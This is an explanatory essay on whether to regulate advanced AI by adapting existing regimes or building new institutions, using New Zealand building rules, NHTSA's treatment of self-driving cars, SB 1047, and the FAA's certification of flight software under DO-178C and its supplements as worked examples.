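# Adapting Existing Regulation or Building New Institutions for Advanced AI

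## What are the options between leaving a rule alone and founding a new agency?

Broadly, governments can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) either by extending existing regimes, such as aircraft certification or medical-device law, or by passing new statutes and setting up new agencies. A regime here means a statute together with the agency that applies it, the agency's regulations, and the standards that companies use to show compliance. Under sectoral regulation, the agency responsible for a field such as aviation or banking also regulates the AI in that field. A purpose-built regime is a new statute, and often a new agency, for one technology or one risk.

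By August 2026, three US states had enacted statutes on how developers of the most capable models manage safety, and Congress was considering its own measures, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). New laws get most of the attention, but there are six steps between leaving a rule unchanged and founding an agency. The one a government needs depends on which layer of the regime is the obstacle.

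### The layers of a regime

New Zealand's rules on smoke alarms in houses show the layers clearly, because the government publishes each one separately. At the top is a statute, the Building Act 2004. Below it is a regulation, the Building Code, which sets out how a building must perform but not how to build it, according to *How the Building Code works*, published by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). Clause F7 of the Code covers warning systems. Its central requirement is that buildings have "appropriate means of warning people to escape to a safe place" in an emergency, and it doesn't mention batteries or wiring.

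The word "appropriate" gives a builder little guidance, so the next layer down sets out means of compliance, which are methods the regulator accepts as showing that someone has met the rule. In New Zealand the most detailed kind is the "acceptable solution", a set of step-by-step instructions from MBIE. If a builder follows the instructions, the local authority that issues building consents must accept the work. The builder can also prove in another way that the building meets the Code. Acceptable solutions cite technical standards, which contain the engineering detail. MBIE also rules on disputes, while local councils do the inspecting.

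The Department of Building and Housing's *Compliance Document for New Zealand Building Code Clause F7 Warning Systems* (2011) allowed battery-powered smoke alarms that were not connected to one another. MBIE's *New Building Code documents published on 2 November 2023* (2023) records a change to this method of meeting the clause. After a twelve-month transition, new homes would need alarms that met a 2021 standard and were interconnected, so that smoke in one room sets off the alarms in the others. The technical guide *BU693 Fire design* confirms that the functional requirement in clause F7 kept the same wording throughout.

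MBIE still consulted the public, starting in May 2022, and received more than 100 detailed submissions, according to its *2022 Building Code update*. Builders who wanted to use the newer standards before the prescribed method included them could do so by making their own case for using them.

A new method of complying with a rule cannot create a new duty, because following the method is voluntary. Scoop's *Smoke Alarms To Be Required In All New Homes* reports that in April 2003 the government amended clause F7 itself to require some means of detecting fire in every new household unit. Changes to the accepted methods can still make compliance harder, though. In the 2023 update MBIE also withdrew, with no transition period, its automatic acceptance of one design method for the supports of hollow-core floors. Engineers may still use that method, but they now have to justify it themselves.

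European aviation has the same structure under other names. The European Commission adopts binding "implementing rules". Below these are non-binding "acceptable means of compliance", and a company that follows one is presumed to have met the rule, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its *FAQ n.19117*. The non-binding documents change often. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* lists 24 new or amended documents between February and November 2026, some of them issued to reflect changes in the binding rules.

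### Seven options in order of increasing change

| Option | Who can take it | What it can alter | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret a rule | The agency, usually through its lawyers | What a word in the rule covers | The text and every requirement in it |
| Accept an alternative method on one project | The agency or local authority, on an applicant's proposal | The evidence for that project | The rule and the level of safety behind it |
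| Add a supplement | The body that writes the standard, with the regulator's recognition | The accepted evidence for one technique | The rule that the evidence serves |
| Amend the regulation | The agency or ministry, usually after public comment | The requirement itself | The agency's powers under its statute |
| Give an existing agency new statutory power | The legislature | What the agency may demand or forbid | The agency's staff and its older duties |
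| Pass a new statute for an existing agency | The legislature | The duties on companies | The identity of the enforcer |
| Found a new agency | The legislature | Every layer, including who is in charge | Other agencies' powers, unless the statute moves them |

An agency can reinterpret a rule without changing its text. In November 2015, Google's self-driving car unit sent the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a design for a car that needed no human driver. The agency's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied on 4 February 2016 that for this design NHTSA would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system rather than any of the people in the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Software Qualifies as a Driver, Says U.S. Safety Agency* (2016). This did not make driverless cars legal for public use, as Fortune (2016) pointed out, and Google still had to find a way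 to certify software against a standard for cars with human drivers. An agency also cannot remove a requirement by interpretation, so if the rule calls for a foot-operated brake pedal, the car needs one even when software is driving.

The second option deals with one applicant at a time. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* describes how an organisation in European aviation may propose an alternative means of compliance, with evidence that it meets the intent of the rule. The organisation's aviation authority must approve the alternative before it is used, and then notifies EASA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar power under eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. It may certify an aircraft that does not meet an airworthiness provision if other factors provide "an equivalent level of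 safety".

The FAA also has a tool for the reverse problem, where the existing rules contain no adequate standard for a novel feature of a design. It issues a special condition, a binding requirement for that one design. For aircraft that fit no category at all, such as airships, it can assemble requirements from the rules for other aircraft. The benchmark in each case is the safety level of the existing regulations, so these tools work best when a new design is similar enough to an old one for someone to judge equivalence. A decision on one design also determines very little for the next applicant, although in New Zealand a builder can cite an earlier acceptance of a comparable building as evidence, according to MBIE's *Alternative solutions for compliance with the Building Code*.

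A supplement makes the accommodation general. It adds, modifies or removes objectives of a core standard for one technique, and works only alongside that standard. The best-known examples belong to DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, which the FAA recognises through guidance documents called advisory circulars. New Zealand's Building Product Specifications, which MBIE introduced in July 2025, are loosely similar. They contain detailed requirements for materials and products, but a builder can show compliance only by using them with the recipe that cites them.

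Sometimes the obstacle is the regulation's own text, and the agency has to amend it. The US brake standard requires a foot-operated pedal for the service brakes, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, which makes no sense in a car without manual controls. In June 2026, more than ten years after the letter to Google, NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will drive. The proposal keeps the stopping-distance requirements, so it separates the result the regulator cares about from the equipment that used to deliver it.

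An agency can do all of this within its existing powers. When those powers are not enough, a legislature has to act, and the smallest change it can make is to expand them. Congress did this in 1976, when it amended the US food and drug statute to let the Food and Drug Administration require evidence of safety and effectiveness before certain medical devices went on sale. The agency already had inspectors and a body of rules.

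A new statute enforced by an existing agency goes further, because its duties are written from scratch. California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047 of 2024 took this approach. It would have required developers of very large AI models to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued for damages, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The governor vetoed the bill that September. In practice, the line between this option and the previous one is blurry, because a legislature can put much the same provisions in an old act or a new one.

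Founding an agency is the largest step, though there are smaller versions of it. The draft memo *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, from the US policy organisation Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compares three forms an AI authority could take: a standalone agency, a new office inside an existing agency, and a unit in the Executive Office of the President. Only the first is fully a new agency. The presidential unit could not regulate directly and would depend on the sectoral agencies to act. The founders also have to decide whether the technical work is done by permanent staff, by academics and industry fellows on rotation, or by outside contractors. A new agency begins without regulations or accepted methods of its own, so it still has to establish both after the law passes.

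### Products, uses and developers

Whichever option a government picks, it also has to decide whom or what to regulate, and it can choose more than one target. For example, a car must meet safety standards before sale, its owner must obey the speed limit, and its manufacturer has obligations such as recalling defective vehicles.

Product regulation applies to the product itself, typically before anyone can sell it, and medicines are the standard example. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this suits drugs because drug development changes slowly and because a drugmaker rarely does anything after shipping a pill that makes it riskier. The nearest equivalent in AI is regulating models. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million.

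Regulation of a use binds whoever employs a tool for a given purpose. A Texas proposal, House Bill 1709, would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that materially affected people's access to such things as jobs, loans or housing-related services

The bill covered developers, distributors and all users except small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. They also argue more generally that the user of a model can seldom detect a fault that arose in training.

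Developer regulation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call entity-based, puts the duties on the company. US law regulates many banks this way, with requirements that depend on the size of the institution. For AI, the duties could cover matters not tied to any single product, such as how a firm vets its staff or guards its research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this approach and give the example of a law that would apply to any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Spending is also a proxy, so a firm that reached the same capabilities while spending less would escape the law. They also note that a statute can mix the types, so that a model triggers company-wide duties.

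### Frontier models and the missing sector

Much of the debate about new institutions concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Which models qualify therefore keeps changing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also made potential danger part of the definition. They defined frontier models as highly capable models, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

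Lawmakers have relied on measurable criteria, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that this correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But the correlation doesn't always hold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

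Software that flies an aircraft clearly falls under the aviation regulator, but a general-purpose model doesn't fall under any one regulator. Developers release it through chatbots, programming interfaces or open download, and other companies build it into products in many fields, some of them safety-critical. An aviation agency can examine how the model behaves in a cockpit, and a medical regulator how it behaves in a clinic, but neither is responsible for the model as a whole. Some risks also arise before the model reaches any of these products, such as when a developer runs a powerful model internally or a thief copies its design. Narrow systems are easier to assign to a regulator. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, would leave a model that searches for toxic compounds to existing law, amended where it is unclear.

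"Adapt" and "build" are therefore the ends of a range, and a government can be at several points on it at once. It might amend a brake standard for driverless cars while it drafts a statute for frontier developers. For each risk, it has to work out whether changing one layer of an existing regime would be enough to cover the new technology, or whether the risk calls for powers and expertise that no existing agency has.

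## How did aviation approve software under rules that do not mention it?

Airliner software is probably the clearest example of a regulator changing only the means of compliance. The main US rule on the safety of aircraft systems dates from 1970, and the current text, which the FAA adopted in August 2024, still doesn't contain the word "software". Since the early 1980s, the FAA has judged flight software with the help of an industry standard, DO-178. Committees have rewritten DO-178 three times without needing a new rule.

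### A rule about consequences

The rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in Part 25, which covers airliners and other large aircraft. It deals with "failure conditions", meaning the effects of a fault on the aircraft and the people in it, whichever component causes the fault. Under the text in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", and a major one "remote".

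The rule attaches no numbers to these words. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) supplies them as guidelines for applicants who calculate probabilities. The software levels in DO-178 follow the same severity scale, and the current version, DO-178C, sets a different number of objectives for each level.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability allowed | Guideline per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
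|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries; much more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Some discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less, for reference only | D | 26 |
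| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | None | E | 0 |

The circular recounts the fairly rough origin of the one-in-a-billion figure in an appendix. While certifying Concorde in the 1960s, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. The FAA adopted the result in 1982, but an applicant whose calculation comes out below one in a billion still fails if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

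### Why nobody can measure the probability for software

The calculation is straightforward for a pump because engineers know from service records how often similar pumps break. If two independent pumps each fail about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is there from the first day and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. A backup computer running the same program has the same error. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, by the Boeing engineer Elliott (2011), opens with the standard example, the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit into 16 bits, and the program didn't handle the resulting exception. The backup unit ran identical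 code and had already shut down for the same reason. That code had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large number.

Testing can't supply the missing probability either, even if we assume that software failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours would then be e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, the point at which that chance falls to 0.05 for a rate of one in a billion. This would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines more than three centuries. The test conditions would have to match real flights, and the count would start again after every change to the program.

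The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but says it may be impossible for complex or integrated ones because nobody can determine all their possible states. Its alternative is "development assurance", a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The effort has to be more rigorous when the possible effect on the aircraft is worse.

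When the FAA approves level A software, it has found that the developer did the work that the standard prescribes for software whose failure could be catastrophic. It accepts this in place of a finding that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

### What DO-178 asks of a developer

RTCA, a US non-profit that develops aviation standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE prepared the first version between 1980 and 1982 as a set of best practices. According to Elliott, it set no specific objectives and left unclear what documents the authorities needed to see. DO-178A followed in 1985 with much stricter requirements, just as many companies new to avionics were starting to write software. Elliott recalls that entire projects failed because the applicant and the authority interpreted the standard differently, and that authorities in different regions applied it in different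 ways. DO-178B introduced the present levels in 1992 and put more emphasis on testing against requirements. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-178C, from 2011, as the current version.

The standard now has three kinds of content: objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show the objectives have been met. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but the higher levels also require more of the checking to be independent, meaning that someone other than the author does it. The requirements drop most at level D, where the source code isn't part of the approved design data.

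One of the objectives that applies only at level A has the unfriendly name of "modified condition/decision coverage". It requires tests showing that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a simplified program for ground spoilers, the panels on the wing that help an aircraft slow down after landing. It deploys them if the pilot has armed them and either weight is resting on both main landing-gear legs or the wheels are spinning fast. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

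| Armed | Weight on both legs | Wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in the weight, the second and third only in the wheels, and the first and last only in the arming.

The developer states in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification how it will meet this objective, and sets out the method in a verification plan. Engineers then write test cases and expected results from the requirements rather than the code, and run the tests while a tool records which conditions have been exercised. A gap in the record means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. The team resolves each gap and keeps the test procedures and results. In an accomplishment summary, the developer reports to the FAA where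 the work departed from the plan and which problems remain open. Elliott complains that this objective is so specific that it in effect prescribes a method, because no other way of meeting it is feasible.

### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

A private standard has no legal force until a regulator connects it to a rule. The FAA did this for DO-178C in Advisory Circular 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A company that chooses it must then follow it "in all applicable respects", including every objective for the software's level. The circular also recognises three supplements for particular programming techniques.

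So the standard is optional, but a developer who uses it must follow all of it, because its objectives depend on one another. For example, measuring how thoroughly the tests exercised the code proves little if nobody has checked the requirements the tests were based on.

Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. The FAA keeps more discretion than a New Zealand council has over an acceptable solution. In its circular on system safety, it reserves the right to ask for more evidence if it learns that following the guidance would not achieve compliance.

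The FAA's 2017 circular also allows companies whose procedures followed the older DO-178B to keep using them for new software. The procedures must have no known deficiencies, must already have produced software of at least the same level for a certified product, and must not have changed significantly. The company also can't claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. This spared experienced firms an expensive conversion, but it left two generations of the standard in use at once.

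### Proposing a different method

Advisory Circular 20-171, the FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011), makes "not the only means" usable in practice by setting out a procedure for getting another method approved. It covers replacing all or part of DO-178B, the version of the standard in use at the time.

Suppose a company makes a level A controller for a fuel valve. The program reads two sensors, each reporting a whole number from 0 to 255, and does not store earlier readings, so there are 65,536 possible pairs of readings. The company would rather test every pair than measure condition/decision coverage.

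The company's first step is to talk to the FAA before building anything, ideally before it applies, and to bring a preliminary certification plan. The FAA can then decide how closely to be involved and whether to call in its specialists. If the company hopes to sell abroad, it should also approach the foreign authorities at this stage.

Next it has to describe the intent of each objective it wants to replace. In this case, measuring coverage is meant to reveal both behaviour that the tests missed and code that serves no requirement.

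The hard part is then to show that the alternative gives the same level of assurance. The circular allows an applicant to draw on industry practice, research findings and other scientific evidence. Testing all 65,536 pairs achieves the first purpose, provided the company can prove that the program has no memory. If it had memory, the result might depend on the order of the readings, and the tests would no longer be exhaustive. The second purpose requires more than testing, because no test can run code that no input triggers, and a later modification might activate that code. The company therefore adds a review that traces every instruction in the compiled program to a requirement.

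The FAA responds with an issue paper, a document that records and settles a certification question on one project. The paper describes the alternative method, how it supports compliance, and how the parties will know whether the FAA has accepted it. It also sets the extent of the FAA's involvement and summarises how the parties resolved any disagreements. For a modest proposal, the responsible office can skip the issue paper and approve the method through the ordinary software plans.

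The company must then carry out what it proposed and show that it did. The minimum evidence includes a planning document, a summary of deviations and open problems, an index of the exact software configuration, and an explanation of how the alternative will affect later modifications. In this example, the company would explain that it reruns all 65,536 tests and repeats the review after any change. A company that proposes its alternative late in the project must submit an analysis of the gap between what it planned and what it did, and may face delays.

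The circular also warns that other certification authorities may reject an alternative that the FAA has accepted. If EASA did so here, the company would have to measure coverage anyway and pay for both methods. A manufacturer that sells worldwide therefore has a strong reason to stay with DO-178 even when it has a better method.

### When the rules have a gap

DO-178 helps an applicant show that software meets its requirements. It does not help when software makes possible a kind of aircraft that the regulations never anticipated, such as fly-by-wire aircraft. In these aircraft, computers receive the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces electrically or hydraulically, with no direct linkage of cables and rods. Pilots could often feel through a mechanical linkage that a surface was near the end of its travel, but they may not feel this through a stick connected only to a computer.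 Computers can also reduce the loads on a wing in a gust, which raises the question of how strong the wing has to be if the computers fail.

The FAA can deal with such mismatches by adding a special condition, finding an equivalent level of safety, or granting an exemption from a requirement. For fly-by-wire, a special condition might require a warning that the controls are near their limit, and an equivalence finding might accept a cockpit display where a rule assumed the pilot would feel a force.

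The FAA says that until 2024 it handled the effects of new flight-control technology on handling and structural strength through special conditions and equivalence findings. It had given the flight-control questions to an advisory working group in 1998, so it relied on case-by-case approval for at least 26 years. The 2024 rule made the requirements general. An aircraft must now indicate to the crew when the main controls are near the limit of their authority, and alert them when the system enters a mode that significantly degrades normal handling. For structures, the applicant multiplies the hourly probability of a system failure by the average time the aircraft spends in the failed state, and the required margin of strength depends on the result.

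Special conditions remain a routine part of certification. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2019), issued in mid-2019 for large glass panels in the cabin of a Dassault business jet, was number 751 in the Part 25 series. By March 2026 the series had reached 887, an increase of about twenty a year. Number 887, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), covers rechargeable lithium batteries in the emergency lighting of a small Textron jet. Every mobile phone has this kind of battery, but the FAA calls them "novel or unusual" compared with the technology that its standards envisioned. Another special condition, included in a June 2026 list from the repair-station association ARSA (2026), covers a modification that lets outside networks reach previously isolated electronics on the Boeing 757.

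In June 2026 the FAA proposed to write some of these repeated decisions into Part 25. The agency argued in its notice that codifying "frequently issued exemptions and special conditions" would cut costs and certification time while maintaining or improving safety (quoted in Ryan 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). Each one-off decision can require extra data from the applicant and further analysis by the FAA before either side knows which requirements apply. The proposal would also bring US rules closer to European ones, which could benefit manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus (Shepardson 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*, Reuters). The FAA later extended the comment period to 24 September 2026 (FAA, *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*).

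The proposal is good evidence that case-by-case approval works as a temporary measure but becomes wasteful if it is permanent. The individual decisions let designs go ahead and gave the FAA the experience to write a general rule. But the FAA still has to write that rule, and until it does, each applicant must repeat an argument that others have already won. The changes Ryan describes are mostly about cabins and propulsion controls, such as exit signs, lavatory fire protection, medical stretchers, and the levers that control propellers. Similar requests recur in these areas, so the FAA can see what a general rule should contain. It would be much harder to write a general rule this way for a technology that looked different in every application.

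### Does DO-178 work?

Airliners have carried critical software for decades, and accidents in which a program failed to meet its requirements are very rare. Defenders of DO-178 can fairly cite this record, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the standard.

In several of the best-known accidents involving flight software, the program did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong for the situation. Elliott's slides use Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran a wet runway in Warsaw in September 1993, to illustrate a hazardous failure. The Airbus A320 touched down on one main leg first, and its wheels were slow to spin up on the water. The spoilers did not deploy for about nine seconds, and two people died. The aircraft's state matched the second row of the table for the simplified spoiler program above: spoilers armed, weight not on both legs, wheels not spinning.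 The program would have passed that test, and complete coverage would not have revealed the problem. The 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 also resulted largely from what engineers had specified the software should do.

Any assessment of the regime should include such cases, because the regime approved both the requirements and the code. But it would be unfair to blame DO-178 alone, since the requirements come from the wider system safety process.

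Accidents are also hard to sort by cause. Elliott's example of a catastrophic software failure is an Air Transat flight that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in August 2001. The slides attribute this to the fuel management system, but investigators traced the fuel loss to a leak that followed a maintenance error on an engine.

Even 100 million flight hours without a catastrophic software failure would not be enough to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure. By the same arithmetic as before, that record would support, at 95% confidence, only a rate below about three failures per 100 million hours, which is thirty times the guideline figure.

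The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Nearly all certified airliner software of recent decades has followed some version of DO-178, but airliners in that period also had redundant computers, trained pilots, regular maintenance and regulators who examined the designs. The FAA's explanation for keeping the Concorde-era probabilities credits the acceptable service record to fail-safe design together with its qualitative and quantitative guidance, without singling out the software standard. Comparing level A programs with level D programs wouldn't isolate the standard's effect either, because engineers give the most critical functions more backups as well as more scrutiny.

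Some companies still use DO-178B procedures while others use DO-178C. Comparing the problems found in software from each looks like a more promising natural experiment, though selection could bias it. The FAA lets a company keep the older procedures only if they have a successful history and no known deficiencies, so the DO-178B group would consist of firms that were already good at this work. A favourable result for that group could reflect their experience as easily as the standard they followed.

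## How did the DO-178C supplements admit new software techniques?

By the early 2000s, programmers were using techniques that the 1992 standard, DO-178B, barely covered. RTCA and EUROCAE responded in 2011 with DO-178C. They kept the principles of the old standard and put most of the material on new techniques into three supplements.

### Three techniques that did not fit

DO-178B describes software development as a sequence of steps. The developer first writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from directly. A programmer then writes source code, and a compiler turns it into object code, which the computer runs. Every piece of code and every test must trace back to a requirement. Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, note that this process implies a traditional program with a fixed structure.

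In model-based development, engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, and a tool often generates the source code from it. The diagram could count as a high-level requirement, a low-level requirement, or both. Watrous (2005), then RTCA's president, wrote in *Software Specs* that DO-178B offered little guidance on this.

Object-oriented programming organises a program around types of data, called classes. A subclass inherits the operations of its parent class and can replace them with its own. For example, a program might have a general class for height sensors, with one subclass for radio altimeters and another for air-pressure sensors. The same line of code requests a height from either type, but the code that runs depends on which sensor the program is using at that moment, so testing the line with one sensor reveals little about the other. Watrous reports that the FAA was concerned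 about whether such programs behave predictably, and Brosgol and Comar add that many people who assessed software for the FAA were not experts in programming languages.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program has a given property. They were attractive because verification could cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). But DO-178B was written on the assumption that developers would use only testing to show that object code meets its requirements. It also required them to measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measure doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof doesn't run the code.

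### Approval one project at a time

Until a new standard was ready, the FAA used issue papers to assess these techniques case by case, and an international group of certification authorities published its own papers. From 2002, Airbus used proofs in place of some tests through the route for alternative methods, after working with the authorities to get the method authorised.

This let the techniques into aircraft years before the standard covered them. But the guidance was spread across many documents, and much depended on the judgement of individual assessors. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), one goal of the revision was to bring the guidance together in a document that industry and regulators had agreed on.

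### A revised core and four new documents

The committee performed what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery" on DO-178B rather than removing its prescriptive parts and rebuilding the standard around goals. Some members objected, but the committee reasoned that DO-178B worked and that experience with goal-based standards elsewhere had been mixed. Pothon writes that the committee wanted to improve the standard "without raising the bar".

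The core did change somewhat. From DO-178B to DO-178C, the number of objectives rose from 66 to 71 for level A software and fell from 28 to 26 for level D. Some of the changes spell out what Pothon calls "hidden objectives", which DO-178B had not listed. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) rates most revisions to the core as moderate, meaning that the basic concepts are the same but FAA engineers have to evaluate something extra, so even an experienced company still had work to do.

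| Document | Subject | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| DO-331 | Model-based development | Requires requirements outside the model and sets conditions for using simulation as evidence |
| DO-332 | Object-oriented programming | Adds checks that a subclass can safely stand in for its parent |
| DO-333 | Formal methods | Allows proof to replace some tests and replaces the measurement of code coverage |
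| DO-330 | Software tools | Sets out how to show that a tool is trustworthy enough for its job |

DO-330 isn't a supplement, because it has its own complete set of objectives. The committee also wanted other industries, such as carmaking and medical devices, to be able to use it.

Under DO-330, the scrutiny a tool receives depends on the harm it could do. A code generator can put an error into the program, so for level A software it has to meet TQL-1, the strictest of five tool qualification levels. A proof tool can't insert an error but might miss one. At level A, it has to meet TQL-4 if the company uses its results to justify reducing another check, and only TQL-5 otherwise.

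### How a supplement changes the objectives

The FAA expects a developer who uses one of these techniques under DO-178C to apply the matching supplement. The developer starts with the core objectives for the software's level and then makes the changes the supplement calls for.

DO-332 adds an objective, which in the draft that Brosgol and Comar describe is to verify that any subclass can safely replace its parent. Suppose the general height sensor in the earlier example must give a reading at any altitude. A radio altimeter works only fairly close to the ground, so a program that treats it as a general height sensor might get no valid reading at cruising altitude. Under the draft, the developer can catch this kind of error by proving that the substitution is safe, running all the parent's tests on the subclass, or testing every version of an operation that could run at each point where the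 program calls it.

DO-331 applies the existing objectives to models. A company that tested model-generated code only against the model would miss any mistake in the model, so the supplement calls for "parent" requirements that exist outside it. Lionne (2011) explains in *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* that if one model serves as both the high-level and the low-level requirements, the company has to show that the object code complies with both the model and the parent requirements. Simulation can satisfy some objectives, but it can't replace tests of how the software and hardware work together. The FAA also wants a detailed justification for each review objective that a company plans to meet through simulation.

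For requirements that a developer verifies by proof, DO-333 replaces code coverage measurement with four other checks, which the example below describes.

A company can use several supplements on one program. Its certification plan then has to state which objectives from which documents apply to each component. An imaginary flight-control program might divide up like this:

| Component | How the company develops it | Documents |
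|---|---|---|
| Control laws | A model, with a tool generating the code | DO-178C and DO-331, plus DO-330 for the code generator if nobody checks its output |
| Maintenance log | Object-oriented code | DO-178C and DO-332 |
| Command limiter | Handwritten code, with a proof | DO-178C and DO-333, plus DO-330 for the proof tool |

If the company also wanted to prove something about the generated code for the control laws, it would have to add DO-333 to the first row.

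### Replacing tests with a proof

The command limiter shows how a proof can replace low-level tests. Suppose it is a short function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, the angle *c* that the flight computer has commanded for a control surface and the largest angle *m* allowed in either direction at the current speed. The function returns *c* if it is within the limit, and otherwise returns the nearest allowed angle.

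A tester would normally try a few commands inside the limit, outside it and exactly on it, and then measure the coverage. The company in the earlier fuel valve example tested every possible input, but that isn't realistic here. There are about 18 billion billion pairs, and a computer checking a billion a second would need almost 600 years.

Airbus calls its alternative "unit proof". Moy and Ledinot describe how it works. While designing the software, an engineer writes the low-level requirement in formal logic, as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result *r*. For the limiter these would be:

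- Precondition: *m* ≥ 0.
- Postcondition: if *c* > *m*, then *r* = *m*; if *c* < −*m*, then *r* = −*m*; otherwise *r* = *c*.

An engineer then writes the function in the programming language C and gives both the code and the formal requirement to a proof tool. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe one such tool, Caveat, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. Caveat works out what must be true for the postcondition to hold after the code has run, then tries to prove that it is always true. If the function mistakenly returns *c* when the command is above the limit, the tool has to prove that *c* equals *m* whenever *c* is greater than *m*. This is false, so the proof fails and the engineer investigates. If the function is correct, a single proof covers all 18 billion billion pairs except those with a negative *m*, which the precondition rules out.

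DO-333 attaches conditions to the use of formal proof, because a proof is only as reliable as the notation, method and requirements behind it. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the draft version of these conditions. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be "sound", meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Someone must also check that the formal requirement captures the meaning of the original, which was written in ordinary language.

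The four checks that replace code coverage come next:

1. The developer confirms that the proof covers every requirement and justifies all its assumptions. For the limiter, this means showing that the rest of the program never supplies a negative *m*.
2. The developer checks that the requirements specify a result for every possible input. If an engineer had described what happens when *c* is above *m* and when it is below *m*, but not when the two are equal, this check would find the gap.
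3. The developer looks for unintended flows of data. The limiter's result should depend on *c* and *m* and on nothing else, such as a value left over from an earlier calculation.
4. The developer looks for code that serves no requirement. At Airbus, a reviewer searches the source code by hand for parts that can never run, because a proof about the function's results wouldn't reveal them.

Caveat analyses source code, but the aircraft runs object code, and a faulty compiler could introduce an error when translating one into the other. Airbus therefore analyses the object code to make sure that it preserves what Caveat has proved. Airbus also had to qualify Caveat itself under the older rules for verification tools, which meant running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected answers.

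### The testing that remains

The limiter still has to run on the real computer. Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory" and will be the main way of verifying object code. Because Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, it can't prove that the code meets them, so it tests the integrated program instead. These tests also cover timing and interaction with the hardware.

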